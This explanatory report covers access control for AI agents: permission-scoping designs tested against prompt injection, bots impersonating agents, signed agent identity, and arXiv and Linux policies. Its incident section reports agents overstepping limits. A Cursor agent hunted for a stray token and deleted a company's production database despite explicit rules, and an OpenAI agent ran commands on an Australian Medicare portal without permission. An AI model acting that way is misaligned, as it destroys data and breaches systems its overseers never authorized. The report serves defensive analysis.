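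The perfect score shows that the matching software works when the task is clear. The researchers created the altered calls by departing from the task, and they acknowledge that their tasks were favourable. A real customer may say "sort out the coat", which could mean a refund or an exchange.

PAuth could catch the false reason for the coat's return. If the customer's signed request says the coat doesn't fit, "arrived damaged" wouldn't match the reason the shop expects. Progent could catch it too if its model had put the reason in the rule. With PAuth, though, the shop reads the customer's whole instruction, which might include the smallest refund the customer would accept.

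### Which limits stop which attacks

The four designs would respond differently to hidden text on the returns page.

| What the text leads the agent to do | MiniScope | Progent | CaMeL | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the delivery address | Asks the user if this needs a new scope | Blocks it unless someone approves a wider rule | Can't add the step | Asks the user |
| Send the refund to another card | Allows it within a general refund scope | Blocks it if the rule names the card | Keeps the card in the plan, unless the plan takes it from untrusted text | Asks the user |
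| Tell the customer something false | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, such as a rule that private information may go only to people authorized to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned such rules off in their tests, so their results cover attacks that add steps but not attacks that corrupt data within a planned step.

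### Two permitted steps, one double payment

All four systems mainly check whether each call is allowed, but a series of allowed calls can still do harm. Suppose the shop lets the agent request either a refund or store credit for the coat, each up to $80. The agent requests the refund, but the connection times out. The refund is still in the payment queue, so the order record shows nothing paid. The agent then requests store credit and gets it. The refund arrives the next day, and the customer has received $160 for an $80 coat.

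Both credentials were valid, both amounts were within the limit, and nobody attacked the agent. Single-use tokens don't help because the second request used a different token. Shops often recognize a repeated request by its identifier, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that an agent may respond to a timeout with a new plan. It may split the amount or switch tools, and the new request won't carry the old identifier.

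The shop can prevent the double payment by giving both remedies one shared limit. Before sending the refund, it reserves the order's $80 in the same step that checks the balance. It then rejects the request for store credit because nothing is left. The shop has to hold the reservation until it knows whether the refund went through, so a customer whose refund failed has to wait. This limit would also stop an impatient person who tried both buttons.

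Information leaks are harder to prevent. An agent may need to read the customer's inbox for a receipt and to message a marketplace seller about the return. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let a hijacked agent send the customer's private mail to the seller. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes banning certain combinations of permissions. Banning this combination would also stop the return, because the seller needs the order number from the receipt. CaMeL's data rules could in principle let only the order number through, but somebody would have to write that exception.

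Dividing the work between agents doesn't remove the problem. If one agent reads the mail and passes it to another that writes to the seller, neither holds both permissions, but the contents of the mail can still reach the seller. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations of permissions across a company's agents before they start work.

### How often the user has to decide

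Each of these systems can ask a person for approval, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that between 18% and 60% of tasks needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. At 20 tasks a week, a user would have to answer roughly 4 to 12 requests. A simulated user who chose "always allow" soon stopped getting requests, but the agent kept those permissions for every later session.

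In Progent's tests, 6% of rule changes needed approval. PAuth prompted the user on 29 of the 100 tasks as originally worded. The first figure is a share of rule changes and the second is a share of tasks, so they don't show which system is less tiring to use.

None of the figures measures approval fatigue, because no ordinary users took part. The reviewer in Progent's test was assumed to reject malicious addresses and unrestricted payments. A real customer could approve a stranger's card after a month of approving harmless requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests should measure user burden, delay and wrongly refused actions as well as attacks stopped, and notes that there is no agreed standard for doing so.

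### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks also make it easier to write good rules, because the tasks are known in advance and the rule writers usually have complete descriptions of the tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes its program before it receives any output. They also removed 29 maintenance tasks that nobody could complete as written, although real customers also make impossible requests, which an agent has to recognize.

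Most test tasks are short, but a real product return can take two weeks, during which the customer may change their mind, the card may expire and the shop may revise its policy. *Trust Is Not a Score* describes calls that satisfy every permission rule even though the facts behind the permission are out of date. None of the four main evaluations measures how well its system handles such calls.

An agent can also pass a test while holding far too much authority. If it has permission to cancel every order on the account but never uses it, its record of actions looks the same as a tightly limited agent's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring which unauthorized effects the agent could still cause, as well as what happened. It also recommends adding simultaneous requests, cancelled permissions and timeouts like the one that led to the double payment to the tests.

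### Compared with the evidence for detectors

The evidence that permission limits stop specified actions is stronger than the evidence that detectors can keep recognizing agents. A developer can change an agent's mouse movements to evade a detector, but a refund to the wrong card would still break a permission rule. Researchers have repeated the basic result with several designs and models. There is weaker evidence that the rules match what users want, because the tests mostly use clear, short tasks.

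A detector that wrongly flags a person may shut them out of a service, while a permission limit that is too tight stops particular tasks. CaMeL's loss of 13 percentage points, even with strong models, would be high for everyday use. Progent's smaller loss suggests that an agent can keep more flexibility if its users accept some remaining risk.

These systems also need more cooperation than detectors do. Somebody has to install MiniScope, Progent or CaMeL around the agent, and PAuth needs a signed task. When an undeclared agent reaches a shop through a customer's browser, the shop has none of these and can limit only what the account may do. A rule on refunds would apply equally to the agent and the customer, but none of the experiments included people making their own requests, so they don't show how often such rules would hinder customers.

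## Measurements and surveys of systems in use

On a live website, unlike in a laboratory test, nobody knows for certain which visitors are agents, so any count depends on how visitors identify themselves and how detectors classify them. Most published counts come from companies that sell detectors.

### A password attack under an agent's name

In one week of October 2026, software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is called credential stuffing. The fake agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents counted across five industries that week. The figures come from Cequence, which sells bot defences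 and so benefits when impostors look common.

The attackers could use the name freely because a browser or program identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent string, and the sender can write anything there. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes another attacker who posed as 32 AI bots. Ahmed's (2026) *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* reports that this attacker was scanning for exposed passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files.

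A marketplace that decided access by a visitor's claimed name would have had to either let in the password attack or turn away the real agent's users. A limit on failed sign-ins per account might also have missed the attack, because credential stuffing often involves only one or two attempts per account. But a stream of visits only to the sign-in page, with every sign-in failing, is easy to recognize as abuse whatever name the visitor uses.

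### A real agent that looked like a browser

Cequence also found the opposite disguise at a large telecom carrier, where automated traffic presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic first appeared on the carrier's sites in September, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software logged in to customers' accounts, passed the second login check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts.

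A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours, probably because one operator was updating a whole fleet of cloud browsers at once. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

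The update pattern identified a fleet, which is easier than identifying a single visitor. The pattern took two days to appear and wouldn't have helped the carrier decide about an individual login. An agent running in the customer's own browser would update when that browser did. A large employer that updates its staff's computers overnight could produce a similar jump without any AI.

Most agent visits don't involve account permissions. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, Cequence found that 85% were reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. Cequence sells tools for these checks, but its advice is consistent with the argument for limiting risky actions whoever requests them.

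### How many agents identify themselves

Arkose Labs, another seller of bot defences, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw between July and September 2026 included no verified identity. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) also reports that sessions from Meta's personal agent, Muse, rose more than 30-fold in September and that Muse appears to websites as a Chrome browser.

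Arkose Labs decided for itself which sessions were legitimate, and its customers aren't a random sample of websites. Still, it found that 96.8% of sessions by a personal agent called Instinct looked medium or high risk, because the agent used techniques common among attackers. Arkose Labs linked none of Instinct's or Muse's sessions to an attack. A site that blocked agents for looking risky would have shut out almost everyone using Instinct.

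In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a less commercial source, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025.

| What the documentation showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No stated practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| A stable name and address range that sites can check | 7 |
| A Chrome-like name, used from home or local addresses | 6 |
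| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Another agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Developers of business products generally left disclosure to the companies that deployed them.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so an agent with no documented practice might still identify itself, and one with a documented practice might not always follow it. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also counts products, not how much each is used, so one popular agent that looks like Chrome can account for more of a website's traffic than several agents that identify themselves.

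### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove which service it comes from. Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) specify it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a draft for the IETF, which sets many internet standards. Web Bot Auth is for services that want websites to recognize them, whereas Privacy Pass lets visitors prove something while staying anonymous.

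The agent's operator first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain. When the agent asks the shop for an order page, it signs the request with the private key. The request could look like this, with the signature and key fingerprint shortened:

```
GET /orders/48213 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
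Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k3Qx...:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the directory's address. "Signature-Input" lists what the signature covers, which here is the shop's domain ("@authority") and the directory's address. It also gives the signature's start and end times, 60 seconds apart, and the key's fingerprint. The last line is the signature.

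The shop fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key with that fingerprint. It then checks the signature and the times. If everything matches, the shop can record the directory's address as the sender's identity and apply its own rules to that identity. If the directory is unreachable and the shop has no saved key, the request counts as unverified, which Meunier and Major distinguish from invalid.

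In the password attack on the marketplace, the attackers could copy the agent's name, but they couldn't sign requests with its private key. If the genuine agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could refuse unsigned requests that used the agent's name without affecting its real users.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorized. The draft also doesn't cover authenticating human users or expressing delegation. A shop that received a signed refund request would still have to check the customer's permission, the order and the return window. Reyzelman (2026) makes the same point in *Intent, Not Identity*, where knowing a visitor's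 name doesn't settle whether to open the door.

The signature in the example covers the shop's domain but not the page or the action, so anyone who obtained a copy could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. For a refund, the shop could require the signature to also cover the action, the page and a fingerprint of the request's contents.

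The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but a shop that saved a copy will keep accepting it until the copy expires. The directory in the draft's example allows copies to last a day.

A signature also identifies the agent's service but not the customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes servers that can identify only an intermediary acting for many people. If one of the agent's users files repeated false damage claims, the shop may have to block all of the agent's users or none. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial solution, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The ID helps with accountability but doesn't show what the person told the agent to do.

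Meunier and Major write that a site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is human or automated, or whether it is hiding. A shop can therefore use signatures to recognize cooperative agents, but it can't identify other agents by their lack of a signature.

### What happens to agents that give their name

Websites can refuse an agent access because it declares itself. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites, changing only the name in the User-Agent string and keeping the software and network address the same. They also fetched each page three times as Chrome, and counted a refusal under another name only when all three Chrome fetches succeeded.

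| Name in the request | Share of sites refusing it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's agent uses | 21% |
| AI names overall | 18–28%, depending on the name |

Another 5% of sites gave "ChatGPT-User" a different page from the one Chrome received. The repeated Chrome fetches corrected for pages that change between visits. Without that correction, 7.2% of sites would have seemed to treat two identical browsers differently.

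The refusals are partly a reasonable response to impostors. The researchers sent their requests from their own networks, so a site that checked the address could tell that they weren't from OpenAI. To test a genuine agent, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own fetcher, running from one of the company's published addresses, to request a sample of pages. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to send to the researchers' imitation of it. If the same were true of ChatGPT-User, the share of sites refusing the genuine agent would be closer to 5% than 21%.

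That result supports giving agents an identity that sites can verify. But an honest agent from a small developer, with no published address range, was in the same position as the researchers. It could usually get the page by calling itself Chrome, so it had an incentive to hide that it was an agent. Similarly, in the FP-Agent comparison, the only agent that Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked was one that probably identified itself. But the Chen study leaves out login and shopping-cart pages, so it measures whether agents can read pages, not whether they can use accounts.

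Many sites apply few other controls. DataDome, which also sells bot defences, sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular websites, and all ten got through on 65.3% of them (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Some of those sites may have chosen to admit automated readers, so the figure isn't a failure rate. Taken with the refusals by name, it suggests that declared agents can be blocked where many undeclared ones aren't.

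### Who decides which signatures count

Large companies have adopted Web Bot Auth unevenly. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began using it to verify bots that July. Amazon's agent platform and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent sign their requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment schemes on the same foundation. According to Rijo's account of the protocol, Google calls its use experimental and signs only some requests. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default and treat signatures as supplementary. The IETF working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026.

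The draft lets a website and an agent use signatures without earlier contact or a company in between. Cloudflare, however, requires operators to register their key directories before it treats their traffic as verified. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* sets further conditions for a "signed agent", including compliance with Cloudflare's policy.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes the signatures but objects to this programme. Operators have to apply, meet the policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them from the list if their traffic drops off. The critique accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web. A new agent with few users could sign every request correctly and still not get the approval that many sites rely on.

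The Chen study gives this criticism some independent support. It found that a few intermediaries were responsible for the refusals, and that 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers didn't appear in robots.txt, the file where a site publishes its rules for automated visitors. The operator of a refused agent may therefore not know whether the site or its security provider made the decision, or where to appeal.

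Companies that run anti-abuse systems know that these systems obstruct AI agents. Slides about Google's reCAPTCHA, prepared for the IETF group, describe agents as "guilty by association" because automation is so strongly linked with abuse. They conclude that agents will need special treatment to succeed.

### Access inside organizations

A company can let an agent use an employee's account, give it a long-lived key that several programs share, or create a separate identity for it. If Jane and her purchasing agent use the same login, the log entry for a $3,800 payment shows Jane's name whether she or the agent made it. A shared key identifies only the group of programs that use it. A separate identity can show which agent acted, though the company also needs a record of who gave it the task.

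Surveys are a weak guide to how well companies manage authorization for AI agents. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. That category includes both a trial by one team and an agent that pays suppliers.

EMA, a research firm, reports that 33% of enterprises enforce least privilege for agents. Cequence, which sells a product for containing agents, uses the figure to advertise a webinar. Companies could also interpret "enforce least privilege" differently. One might say yes because its agents share an account with few rights. Another might give each agent its own identity but say no because some have more access than they need. The second company would have better logs, so the 33% doesn't measure how many companies can tell staff from agents.

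The products limit what a company can record. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions, while 12 either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. The public documentation for many of the business products doesn't make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

The NIST draft by Booth and colleagues starts with this setting, where one organization controls the accounts, the agents and the logs. The draft proposes a project and isn't binding on companies.

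### A check on Ethereum accounts

Ethereum changed its rules about types of actor for every program on the platform at once, which makes it close to a natural experiment. It is a blockchain on which anyone can publish contracts, which are programs that hold money and follow fixed rules. Until 2025 it had two distinct kinds of account, one controlled by a private key and the other by a contract's code. Only a key-controlled account could start a transaction, but the transaction could then pass through several contracts.

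Some contracts were meant to admit users and keep out other contracts. They compared the account that started the transaction (tx.origin) with the account making the current call (msg.sender). If the two matched, a key-controlled account was calling directly. This check, which some developers named "callerIsUser", did not test whether the caller was human, so a trading bot with its own key passed as easily as a person did.

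The check did have the useful side effect of defending against flash loan attacks, because a caller that passed it couldn't combine the call with others in the same transaction. In a flash loan, the borrower takes a large sum and repays it within a single transaction. Before repaying it, an attacker can use the money to distort a price and profit from a contract that relies on that price.

EIP-7702, a proposal that took effect in May 2025, removed this side effect. It lets the owner of a key-controlled account sign an authorization that makes the account run a contract's code. If the owner then starts a transaction, that code can make a series of calls, and the two values match in each one. An attacker can therefore take out a flash loan, call the protected contract and repay the loan while still passing the check.

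The proposal acknowledges the break and separates three uses of the check. The check still confirms that the caller is a key-controlled account. It no longer protects against flash loans, though the proposal calls this use bad practice and notes that the people who assemble blocks of transactions could already get round it. The check also no longer stops a caller from re-entering a contract before an earlier call has finished. The proposal reports finding no deployed contracts that relied on the check for this purpose, in a search it describes as incomplete.

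The check still correctly identifies the type of account, but that type no longer implies the limit on behaviour that some developers needed. A contract that used a price averaged over a longer period stayed protected against a brief distortion, whatever kind of account was calling. The case shows the risk of using a type of actor to stand in for a limit on behaviour, since a platform can change what that type is able to do. It doesn't show how much money anyone lost.

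### Agents missing from the counts

If a detector recognizes a share *d* of the agents on a site and counts *n* of them, the true number is *n*/*d*, ignoring false alarms. Nobody knows *d* for live traffic. A count of 10,000 could mean 12,500 agents if the detector recognizes 80% of them, or 25,000 if it recognizes 40%.

Imperfect recognition of agents also affects reports of growth. DataDome found that agent traffic on its network rose 41.5% to nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If the share of agent traffic that was recognized rose from 50% to 71%, the measured increase would be about the same with no new agents. Reported growth can also be too low if new agents are harder to recognize than old ones. Several companies report rapid growth, so it is fairly certain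 that agent traffic is rising, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

In an independent study, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to identify web visitors that hide their identity. They built 20 websites that gave each visiting program different invented facts, telling one that Alice comes from New York, for example, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. They then asked 18 AI chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeatedly gave the facts shown to one visitor, that visitor was probably supplying the chatbot with data.

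Using this method, Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots get their information through programs that present themselves as ordinary browsers, and that some of these programs rotate through many names. Some chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown only to search engines' crawlers. A site's content could therefore appear in a chatbot's answers even if the site blocked every declared AI bot. They also found that blocking through robots.txt, or even taking a site offline, had little effect once a search engine or chatbot had stored the site's content.

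The trick works because a chatbot repeats what it has read when anyone asks. An agent returning a coat reports only to its own customer, so the shop has no similar way to find out that an agent made the return.

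## Incidents and institutional practice

Reports of individual failures sometimes show what an agent did after a service let it in, which traffic counts seldom do. Three reports from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to examine whose credential the agent used, what that credential permitted, what the agent did, what the records showed and who accepted responsibility.

### An engineer's role at AWS

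In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reports that the outage lasted about 13 hours in one region in mainland China.

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, was reportedly working under an engineer's AWS role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS said in an email, which longform.social reproduces, that the role had "broader permissions than expected". Engineers reportedly let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in.

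AWS says Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless the user changes that setting. Amazon's public statement doesn't include a log, which could show whether the engineer approved the deletion, had turned the requests off, or approved something that Kiro had described badly.

Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" and misconfigured access controls. It argued that the same role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with none. Amazon then introduced peer review for access to live production systems, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon made the tool, ran the service and employed the engineer, so it had no other company with which to dispute responsibility. Its explanation does not establish who set up the role, which may have been someone other than the engineer who used it.

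### A token for web addresses at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent used a token that PocketOS held for Railway, the company that hosted its data. According to bubbles.town, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. But PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said in an account quoted by the AI Incident Database that the token also had "blanket authority" over Railway's entire programming interface (API).

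The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that a credential didn't match. It searched for another, found the Railway token in an unrelated file, and sent one request to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so the request deleted them too.

Railway received a properly authenticated request, and the token gave no sign that an agent was using it. The agent later wrote an explanation, which Crane published. Particle.news reports that in the explanation, the agent admitted that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. Neely's warning about agents' explanations applies here because PocketOS and Railway can check which token and request deleted the volume, but they can't check the agent's stated reasons in the same way.

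In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's API and an industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it. Railway recovered the data and changed its product. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Tom's Hardware found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could read it, although whoever created it may not have known how much it allowed.

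Railway now applies a 48-hour delay to data deletions made through either its dashboard or its API, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Before the incident, customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the dashboard, but API deletions took effect immediately. People mostly use dashboards and programs mostly use APIs, so the delay protected people from their own mistakes but didn't protect programs in the same way. Railway is also working on making token scopes easier to set.

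### Does it matter that an AI made the mistake?

Amazon is right about what the role made possible, since anyone using it could have deleted the environment, but whether the actor is a person or an AI can still affect how likely a deletion is. Nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything, for example. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, argues that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

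Agents also do more work. If each task has a probability *p* of a destructive mistake, the probability of at least one in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 for both people and agents. An engineer who does 200 tasks a year has a 2% chance of making such a mistake that year, while a group of agents that does 5,000 has a 39% chance. A company can therefore use an overly broad credential for years without an accident, then have one soon after giving the credential to agents, even if the agents are no more careless than its staff.

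This is a good reason to review old credentials before agents use them, but it doesn't justify giving the engineer a broader role than the agent, because neither needs permission to delete a live environment for routine work.

### An Australian portal with no login

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for which it had no credential. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was doing a health research task when it reached the site, a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

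Anyone may request a report from the Australian Medicare portal, but the public has no permission to run commands on its server. An OpenAI agent made the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

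OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Medicare portal while reviewing its records of earlier training and evaluation runs. It was reviewing them because of a separate incident in July at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned about the access from OpenAI's email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the dates, drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI.

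| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity | About 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | 84 |
| September 11 | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency notifies Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 |
| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

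OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had waited about four weeks after finding the activity because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. The agency then took 12 days to ask for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays and worries within the government. Both sides knew by then which company was responsible, but they had no established way to pass on the information quickly.

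### Four failures and what would fix them

The incidents combine several failures that need different remedies.

| Failure | Would a narrower scope fix it? | Would knowing that an AI acted help afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The credential allows too much | Yes, if every credential within reach is narrow | A little, to explain why the request happened |
| Several actors share a credential | No, though it would limit the damage | Yes, to find who or what acted |
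| The action was outside any permission | Not on the service that the actor breaks into | Yes, to trace the operator and look for similar intrusions |
| The owner couldn't have foreseen the act | Partly, because the owner can foresee the limits | Yes, to change how the owner uses the agent |

The PocketOS incident is the clearest case of a credential that allowed too much. If the token had covered only web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion, whoever requested it. But the agent had already responded to one refusal by searching for another credential, and it might have done so again. Narrowing one token works only if the other credentials the agent can reach are also narrow. A delay before deletion is a useful second limit because it works even when nobody has noticed the extra token.

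A shared credential did not fully hide the actor in any of the three incidents. Kiro worked under an engineer's role and Cursor used a company token, but people knew from other evidence that an agent was running. If PocketOS had lost its database overnight and found only its own token in Railway's records, it would reasonably have suspected a thief, cancelled the token and searched for an intruder. If it had known that its own agent was responsible, it would also have moved its credentials out of the agent's reach. A separate credential for each agent lets a company identify the agent responsible without changing what the agent may do.

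The Medicare agent acted outside any permission. Even if Services Australia had scoped every account perfectly, it would not have stopped the agent, which got the server to act without going through an account. The portal needed a repair that would also work against a human attacker. OpenAI controlled the agent's environment, so it could have limited which sites the agent could reach or what kinds of requests it could send. The agency could have learned in June whose agent it was, but only if the agent had signed its requests and somebody had checked the logs. Once OpenAI came forward, the agency could ask it which files the agent had read and whether copies remained.

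Naming an owner in advance would have been easy in all three cases and wouldn't have prevented any of them. The person who set a health research task had little reason to expect an attack on that particular portal. A company that runs such tasks in great numbers is in a different position, because it can expect that some agent will eventually do something similar, even if it can't predict where. The owner of a credential has a comparable advantage if the scope is narrow. PocketOS didn't have to predict that a credential mismatch in staging would lead to a deletion. It needed only to know the worst thing the token could do, and a token limited to web addresses would have made that easy. (Whether an owner is legally liable for an act that nobody foresaw is a separate matter.)

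### How these incidents became public

All three incidents became public partly by luck. Crane wrote a post about PocketOS, and the Financial Times reported the Amazon outage about two months after it happened. OpenAI found the Medicare access because an unrelated incident involving Hugging Face in July prompted it to look through old records. Without that incident, the Australian government might still not know about the access.

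Case reports can't provide a failure rate, because that requires the number of tasks agents carried out and the number of failures, including those nobody noticed. Even when a failure is noticed, a company that restores its database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Three serious failures in a thousand tasks would be alarming, while three in a billion would be a remarkable safety record, and the reports are equally compatible with both.

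Collections of AI incidents also can't show whether agents fail more often than people, because they leave out human failures, such as an employee deleting a production database. They are likely to miss many shared-credential cases as well, since nobody will report a case as an AI incident if the records don't show that an agent acted. The shortage of reported shared-credential cases is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

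### Two papers a month

Some institutions have had to handle large amounts of AI-assisted work from people who are allowed to submit it. arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, limits how much each person can submit. Its policy allows authors to use AI as a research tool, and it doesn't try to determine whether an AI wrote a paper.

arXiv once relied on human slowness, much like the shop that never wrote down how many refunds a clerk could issue. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast somebody could produce independent papers. The volunteer moderators restricted submitters who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit unclear, so on October 1, 2026, arXiv capped every submitter at two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out a better rule.

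Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions in its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years, according to 闻乐 (2026). arXiv has also complained of thin papers and "salami papers", which spread one piece of research across several submissions. The cap applies in every field. A rejected paper still uses up half the month's allowance, because moderators spend time on a paper whether or not they accept it.

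*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, up 4.4% from September. Growth over the previous two years averaged about 2.8% a month, which would have produced roughly 41,500 submissions in October, so the total shows no sign that the cap reduced submissions. The article also reports prolific authors defending their output.

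That isn't enough to call the cap a failure. It affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and the total doesn't show how many of them there were. Suppose 300 people had each planned to submit five. Holding them to two would remove 900 papers, about 2% of October's total, and ordinary variation between months could hide that. A better test would be whether heavy submitters now take up a smaller share of the moderators' time. arXiv could also check whether researchers who split one study into several papers have started combining them, since the cap gives them a new reason to do so.

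The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting. Six colleagues could submit 12 papers a month within the rules and without false accounts. Extra accounts would also get around the cap, as they do with any per-account limit. Unlike an invented submitter, who has nothing to lose, each co-author who takes a turn puts their own allowance at stake.

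How much the cap hinders honest people depends on how they work. A researcher who finishes three sound papers in October, without any AI, has to hold one back until November. A professor who usually submits for a whole group can ask the students to submit their own papers, but somebody working alone can't. Unlike the shop's $8,000 refund cap, arXiv's cap is low enough to delay some people working without AI, and it still lets through two worthless papers a month from anyone. A higher limit for people whose earlier papers passed moderation would help established authors, but newcomers would still have the lower one.

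### A human signature on every patch

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, make a person responsible for AI-written code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch (a proposed code change). Human submitters use that line to certify that they have the right to contribute the code. They must also review anything an AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but it must never send anything itself.

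Until this autumn the documentation also asked contributors to label AI assistance with an "Assisted-by" line, which at first named the tool and the model version. In July, developers proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that the longer version gave software companies free advertising. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentioned that at least one maintainer, a developer who reviews and accepts changes to part of the kernel, removed the labels before accepting patches.

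The label didn't work well. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 changes to one version of the kernel carried it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule, and others deliberately left the label off. One developer wrote on the kernel mailing list that the rule couldn't be enforced because contributors could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise.

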